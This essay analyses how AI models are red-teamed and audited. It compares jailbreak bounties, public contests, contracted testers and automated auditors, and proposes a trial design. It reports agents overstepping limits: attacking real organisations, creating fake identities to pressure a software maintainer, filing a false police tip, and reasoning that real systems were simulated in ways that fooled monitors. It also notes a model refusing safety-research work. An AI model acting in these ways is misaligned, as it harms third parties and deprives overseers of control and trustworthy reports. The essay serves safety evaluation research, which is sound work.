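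The teams had three days to find the objective and did not know how the researchers had planted it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model in unusual ways, and using tools that identify which concepts are active inside it. The fourth team, like most contestants, could only exchange messages with the model, and it did not find the objective.

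Four teams are too few to settle how much access matters. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The experiment may also overstate how useful training data is for finding flaws, because this flaw came from documents that described it outright. Training data may contain no such description of an accidental flaw. In a follow-up study, the researchers got useful information from the model through conversation alone, although by then they knew what they were looking for.

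An organizer who plants flaws, as DARPA did in its Cyber Grand Challenge, can measure coverage because the organizer knows how many there are. If an organizer plants 20 failures and a team finds 12, the team's estimated coverage is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If the team also finds six failures that nobody planted, and these were about as hard to find as the planted ones, the model probably had around ten unplanted failures, of which about four remain hidden.

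That estimate would be too optimistic if accidental failures are harder to find than planted ones. A single planted objective, like the one in this experiment, can show which teams succeed but gives little evidence of how much of a model's bad behavior any team would find. Measuring how much they would find would take many planted flaws of different kinds, and enough teams at each level of access to separate skill from luck.

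### Failures that nobody was looking for

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to test AI agents' hacking skills. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

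AISI discovered this when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. AISI admitted it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

Under those conditions, the behavior occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The combination of conditions was unusual. The agents had open internet access and no filters, and in some runs a badly written prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent broke out of the task's intended limits.

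Anthropic had already found similar behavior in its own records. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by one partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

A company's access to its own logs helps little until a person or program reads the right ones. In October, Anthropic reported a further set of unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one that began when Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the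 police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the model submitted it.

Before these incidents, a contest organizer had little reason to list "deceives a stranger" or "gives the police false information" as a target, though either would have been easy to add. AISI had not anticipated behavior this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

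The usual way of rewarding contestants would also have worked poorly here. Contestants win by getting a model to misbehave, but these agents misbehaved during tasks their operators considered routine. A contestant who gave an agent a genuine task and waited for it to go wrong would spend a lot of time for a small chance of a prize. A paid tester or an employee can notice such a failure while doing other work.

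A realistic contest would also have put strangers at risk. About 8% of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action. If a thousand entrants each ran the same test ten times, at the same rate, around 800 runs would include an action against a real person or organization. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. If those requirements are strict, a public contest would have trouble meeting them.

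Once somebody has described a failure, a simulation can make it safe enough for others to study. In a test Anthropic modeled on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In another set of case studies, Anthropic researchers argue that concrete examples, such as an agent altering records, allow developers and evaluators to measure similar failures. These examples could also serve as contest targets. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so a contest might mainly show how models behave in contests.

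Some failures also take longer to appear than a scheduled test allows. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behavior emerged only afterward, during monitored internal use. The agents in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, so the longest run would not have fit into a one-day review. A contest lasting several weeks could allow more time, but entrants would have to pay for long runs or the sponsor would have to limit them.

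Institutional testers can also report findings outside their original question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. They had access to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They confirmed no sabotage, but found that this version often refused to help with safety research, a result that a prize for the first proof of sabotage would not have rewarded.

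### Automated auditing inside the company

Developers increasingly use AI systems to do this kind of testing and reading. Some automated auditors hold thousands of conversations with a model to provoke bad behavior, while others search records of its training, testing and internal use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company uses to monitor tests as they run, block an agent that tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and alert a person.

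Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows how much material such tools can cover. It began with about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

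No contest could pay people to read 9.2 million transcripts, even if the developer were willing to show them its logs. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 380 years of full-time work. An AI system could read them for $460,000 at an assumed 5 cents per transcript, but the real price depends heavily on length, since a transcript of a 30-hour run can be as long as a shelf of books.

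The recall of these tools, meaning the share of actual failures they find, is less clear. Anthropic knew of only four incidents against which to check its larger search. The initial search had caught three of them, and the larger one caught all four. Finding all four is a useful test of the method, but it doesn't show how many unknown incidents the first pass discarded.

Planted flaws give a better measure, although the published figures are from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic tested an AI agent on the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden objective. The agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and combining the results of many attempts raised this to 42%. If attempts succeeded independently, five of them would include a correct answer about half the time, so the agent was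 either repeating its mistakes or failing to recognize the right answer when it had one. Another agent, which held hundreds of short conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviors.

Anthropic had better tools, but it acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for that behavior but expects that other gaps remain.

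An automated auditor can also share the weaknesses of the model it examines, especially when the same company trained both. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed this case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

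Anthropic found a possible remedy in the same records. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. A monitor that sees an agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them might avoid some of these errors. But it would also lose information, since a chain of thought sometimes reveals a plan before the agent acts on it. A developer could also use another company's model as the monitor, though many models are trained on much of the same text and may make similar mistakes.

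### What cheap automated search leaves for outsiders

The value of a contest, like that of a software bounty, depends on how many failures outsiders find that the developer would have missed, and better automated search lowers that number. If a $200,000 contest uncovers 40 failure modes, each costs $5,000. But if the developer's own tools would have found 36 of them before release, the developer is paying $50,000 for each of the four it would have missed.

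A sponsor can avoid some of this waste by running its automated search first and paying outsiders only for failures the search missed. It could show invited searchers a list of the failures already found. A public contest would have to keep much of that list secret because the list would help attackers, so entrants could spend days on a failure the sponsor already knew about. Paying a small amount for independent rediscoveries would partly compensate them and help the sponsor estimate how much its tools' findings overlap with the crowd's.

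Outsiders still bring ideas that the developer's tools don't generate. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated search was strongest on tasks that needed systematic exploration. Such search needs a description of what to look for, or examples to vary, and a lawyer or a nurse may know of a harm that nobody at the company would think to describe. They may be able to test for it with only an ordinary user's access.

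Other outside contributions require access that the public doesn't have. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is only one case, and Anthropic's engineers might have found some of the vulnerabilities later, but it suggests that an outside tester can help even when the company has complete access to its own systems.

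Outsiders can also challenge the developer's account of what a finding means. On July 30, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. After more analysis, it publicly corrected this account, concluding that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness and that it had relied too much on what they wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and a wide range of transcripts. An automated tool could have helped with the analysis, but Anthropic would still have decided what to ask it and whether to publish the answer.

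### Who pays, and who decides what the public learns

The people with the best access to a model usually depend most on its developer. Employees need the company's permission to publish, and the company may prefer to wait. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI appears to have known about this many months before the public did.

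Outside contractors may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR is funded by donations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that this is not enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The staffing concern has some basis, since METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent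 of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A tester who expected to lose access for any criticism would probably not have written that, though nobody can tell what criticism a more cautious evaluator might leave out.

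Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove non-public information from them. METR may say that Anthropic has done this and whether a conclusion depends heavily on the missing information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Readers learned METR's conclusions and that most of the best evidence was missing, but they could not check the reasoning.

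Other redactions matter less. An earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models contained five. METR (2026) read the full version and concluded that none of them significantly limited the public's understanding of the risk. An outside reviewer who may read everything and judge each redaction gives the public some protection that a company's own assurance does not.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors work under broadly similar agreements. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay gives the company time to fix a serious failure, but if it lasts several months, the model could no longer be a leading product by the time customers learn of the failure, and the information would no longer matter to them.

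OpenAI's private biosafety bounty program requires a confidentiality agreement, and in its announcement the company promises a reward but no right to publish. Secrecy makes sense for a method that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it can also prevent bounty hunters from objecting in public when the company decides that a finding doesn't count. Bounty hunters depend less on any one developer than embedded assessors do, because they can move to another program, but they have fewer ways to warn anyone outside the company.

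A private bounty could adopt part of METR's arrangement without revealing dangerous details. The sponsor could let searchers disclose that they had reported a failure, when they did so, and whether the company had accepted it. An independent judge with the necessary clearance could settle disputes and publish how many reports the company had rejected. Searchers would still have to keep their methods secret, but the company could no longer hide the existence of a disputed finding.

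## Cases where different testers attacked the same system

Anthropic has had bounty hunters, contest entrants, government testers and hired firms attack successive versions of its safeguards. Researchers have also run a prize contest and automated attacks against the same set of defenses. These cases come closer to a direct comparison than one company's contest and another company's contractors would, but none is a controlled experiment.

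### Two searches for a universal jailbreak

For the 2024 bounty on its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Over two months they submitted 113 reports. No report showed the model answering all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, so Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

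The public demo in February 2025 lasted a week and had eight levels, each with a forbidden question. Anthropic reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

| | Invitation-only bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 183 active | 339 |
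| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Demonstration version from February 2025 |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automated grader during the attempt |
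| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on questions answered | Nothing at first, then $10,000 and $20,000 for being first |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The prototype was probably harder to break, since it blocked nearly half of all requests. Anthropic had since built a version that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and ran the demo to test the technique before using it in its products.

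Entrants in the demo also had better feedback, because they could see from the grader's results whether an answer was detailed enough, then adjust their approach and try again. A real attacker would get less feedback than either group, because the only way to check dangerous instructions is to try following them.

Bounty participants could earn money for a partial success, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might have found stronger attacks if it had not paid for half-detailed answers. The demo's $20,000 prize, in contrast, was only for a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic did not announce the prize until the third day and later decided to pay all four of the people or teams who passed every level. The bounty cost about $20 per estimated hour of searching and the demo about $15, both much less than hiring testers at $50 an hour.

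Luck could also explain the difference. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a search of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as a jailbreak. One bounty report described a jailbreak that appeared to be universal, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count the report because the classifiers had worked. An attacker would not have cared which part failed, so the testers in each search arguably found one way past the whole system.

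### Later versions, and what a bounty missed

Anthropic then ran bounties on four more designs, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It called a finding high-risk if one method got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
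| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, announced in January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Its rate of high-risk findings was about a quarter of the first design's, but that rate is based on a single finding. If the production version had been exactly as weak as the first design, 198,000 attempts would still have produced at most one high-risk finding about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two designs. It replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted money from partial successes to universal ones.

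The third design is the most informative for comparing bounty hunters with experts. Participants in the well-paid bounty made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic mentions in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The experts attacked a system with the same basic design, under the same definition of success. Anthropic does not give their hours, pay or access, so they may have cost more. The case is strong evidence that an unclaimed bounty does not prove a system is safe, but it does not show which method finds more failures per dollar.

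### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after a much larger effort to break its safeguards. SecurityBrief Asia reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

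Some of these testers partly succeeded. SC Media reports that the UK institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days of testing, it had extended the method to harmful actions with several steps, though it could not complete a long attack. The institute called its results interim because it had so little time. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, used five days of repeated attempts to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but it was working with an earlier version of the safeguards on a different model.

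The bypass that Amazon researchers found led to the June 12 export controls. Under US rules, giving the technology to a noncitizen counts as an export even inside the country, so the controls would have kept some of Anthropic's employees from using the model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so the shutdown applied to everyone and lasted until July 1.

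Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release new ones. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she agreed that the response was excessive, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

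The government evidently thought the finding more serious, but Anthropic says the letter announcing the controls gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders cannot weigh the two arguments. Anthropic has since trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says the company also reportedly agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity.

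Other critics object to the developer judging its own failures. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave argues that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act on any particular finding. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, so he has seen the process firsthand and has a professional interest in how it works.

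People who make a name or a living from jailbreaks also gave accounts. Shortly after the launch, the well-known hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blames the export controls on Pliny's publicity, which conflicts with Anthropic's account and with Axios' reporting. Hall's employer, 0DIN, runs a bounty program and sells a testing tool. 0DIN reported that 11 jailbreaks from its catalog worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8. The drop is plausible, but the count doesn't measure how much harm any of the 11 could do. Anthropic had as strong an interest in a low estimate as 0DIN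 had in a high one.

The paid testers had been looking for a universal jailbreak, and Amazon found only a narrow one, so its finding does not show that outsiders beat the testers at their own task. The number of hours Amazon spent is unknown, and Fortune reports that it is unclear why the company was testing the safeguards. But a sponsor that rewards only universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report a narrow one, and this one led to a major product being off the market for almost three weeks.

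### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic published its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks after the dispute, and invited researchers to submit new jailbreaks through HackerOne. The levels are None, Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level. Judges may raise that level, for instance if the problem has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

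On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would probably belong at the lowest level, like a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today. That judgment depends on which other models the grader tests and how thoroughly, so it would be more convincing if someone other than the developer made it.

The scale is also a poor basis for setting contest rewards. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work and a trusted person has kept it secret. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since few attackers could obtain the method. But a sponsor that set rewards by the total score would pay less for the findings that took the most work. It could calculate rewards without discoverability and still use the full score to decide how fast to act.

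### People against automated attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defenses' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. One defense that had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks let through 96% of the adapted ones.

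They also held a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants tried to hijack AI agents and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which defenses, if any, were running. The top seven earned between $250 and $8,000. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, which another entrant could take by finding a shorter one.

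The automated attacker used one language model to propose attacks and another to score them, then built on the most promising attempts. It could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario, a combination of a task, a model and a defense. The contest and the automated attacker had 29 scenarios in common.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best of the three contestants who tried all 29 | 75% |
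| Automated search | 69% |

The best individual succeeded in only about two more scenarios than the automated search, and the other two people who tried every scenario did worse than the search. The crowd's clear lead came from combining many people's successes.

But Nasr and colleagues compared up to several hundred people per scenario with a single run of the search. If every run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, three runs would break 97% of the scenarios. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, though the researchers expect repeated runs to help considerably. They did not give the two sides equal budgets, and they warn that the cost of an attempt differs greatly between people and programs. Two of the researchers belonged to HackAPrompt, which organizes such contests.

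The result is good evidence that in 2025 a crowd could break defenses that one automated search could not. It is weak evidence about late 2026 because the search ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models would probably do better. Every scenario had a named target that a computer could check, and no contracted team took part.

### What an empty search proves

Sponsors often report that testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. To see what that establishes, suppose testers would find one at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

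e^(−λT).

The chance of finding nothing in T hours falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A search of T hours that finds nothing therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 ÷ T on the rate λ. If the true rate were higher, a search that long would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

| Hours without a find | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | One per 333 hours |
| 1,736 | One per 579 hours |
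| 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours |
| 4,720 | One per 1,573 hours |

None of these bounds is low enough to show that a determined group would fail. If attackers find one failure per 1,000 hours on average, ten attackers who each work 100 hours have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A 3,000-hour search that finds nothing cannot rule out that rate.

How worried a sponsor should remain after testers find nothing depends on what it believed beforehand and how hard the failure would be to find. Sponsors have reason to start out pessimistic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested, although one model's safeguards held for seven hours where an earlier version's had lasted ten minutes. Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 90% chance that a universal jailbreak exists. If testers would find it once per 1,000 hours on average,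 3,000 hours without finding one should lower that probability to 31%. If they would find it only once per 5,000 hours, the probability should still be 83%.

The calculation also treats every hour as equal, which is least realistic for a contest with many casual entrants. Suppose only a tenth of the 3,000 hours came from people with the skills to find the failure. The bound for them is then one discovery per 100 hours, so two of them working 50 hours each could have up to a 63% chance of finding it.

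Testing hours are also more productive when one person works many of them. Participants in Anthropic's later bounties reported spending an average of 27 hours on each universal jailbreak of the first design, and 100 hours on the only one they found for the second. If a jailbreak takes one person 30 hours of preparation before there is any chance of success, 183 people working 16 hours each will never find it. Fifty people working 60 hours each could, with about the same total of 3,000 hours, because each would have 30 hours left after preparing.

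The number of hours is also an estimate. Anthropic divided its usage logs into short periods, counted those in which each person was active, and adjusted the total using surveys of participants. It says the method may overestimate the effort because it relies on people's own reports. In an open contest, the count can also be too low, because entrants may practice on another model or write attack programs on their own computers. Some people also don't report the jailbreaks they find. If only half of successful searchers would report one, 3,000 hours without a report gives an upper bound of one jailbreak per 500 hours instead of one per 1,000.

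In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each query would produce a dangerous answer, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probability they found rose in a regular way as they tried more queries, and by extending the trend they could predict behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such estimates could help testers learn from near misses. If two tests produce no dangerous answers, testers could still tell whether the worst query had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one or a one-in-a-trillion chance.

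These forecasts work best for failures that ordinary use will eventually trigger. They assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who invents a new method breaks that assumption. The tester must also know which behavior to look for and be able to measure very small probabilities, which is easier for a developer than for a contest entrant who sees only finished answers.

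### Designing a fair trial

None of these cases compared a contest with a contracted team on equal terms. A trial could do so by planting flaws, as in the hidden-objective experiment, but in many models. For example, an organization independent of both sides could prepare 20 models and plant nine different flaws in each. An unusual request might trigger some flaws, while others might appear only during long tasks. A lottery would then assign ten models to contests and ten to contracted teams. Separate models would keep either side from learning what the other has found, and the lottery would keep the organizers from giving one side the easier flaws.

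Both sides should have the same total budget for each model, perhaps $200,000. The contest's budget has to cover publicity, computing and judging as well as prizes, and the contracted team's has to cover recruitment and management as well as pay. The organizers should record unpaid hours separately, because a contest that looks cheap to the sponsor may use far more of people's time. The 20 searches would cost $4 million, not counting the work of preparing the models.

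The organizers should not randomly assign people to the two sides in this trial. A contest attracts strangers, while a contract goes to people the sponsor already knows about, and that difference is part of what the sponsor wants to compare. A second trial could recruit one group of testers and randomly assign half to hourly pay and half to prizes. This would show how the form of payment affects people's work, apart from its effect on who takes part.

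In the main trial, contractors and contestants should have the same access to the model. If contractors could examine its weights while contestants could only talk to it, a win for the contractors might be due to their access rather than how the sponsor paid them. The organizers could then give another set of contracted teams deeper access and measure how much it helps. They could also test automated search on a separate set of models with the same budget, as long as the people running it didn't know the planted flaws.

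One panel should judge all the findings without knowing which side they came from. It would use a single severity scale, run every reported attack the same number of times, and count each failure mode once. Testers would work through an interface that logs their time and attempts, so that if they found nothing, readers could see how much they had tried. The organizers should publish the rules in advance and promise to release the results whichever side wins, since contest platforms and testing firms both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

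With 90 flaws per side, a trial would have roughly an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result if contests find 50% of the flaws and contracted teams find 30%. This assumes each flaw is an independent test, but one skilled entrant might find all nine flaws in a model, so the organizers would be wise to use more models. Flaws that are rarely found would require a much larger trial, with about 430 per side to distinguish a 10% chance of finding each flaw from a 5% chance.

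Planted flaws may also be unlike accidental ones. The organizers could check this by having both sides attack one ordinary model at the same time. If the contest found 12 failure modes, the contracted team found eight, and four appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be

12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24.

Together, the two sides would have found 16 of the failures, leaving about eight undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if both sides had mostly found the obvious failures, and it would leave out any failure that neither side could have found.
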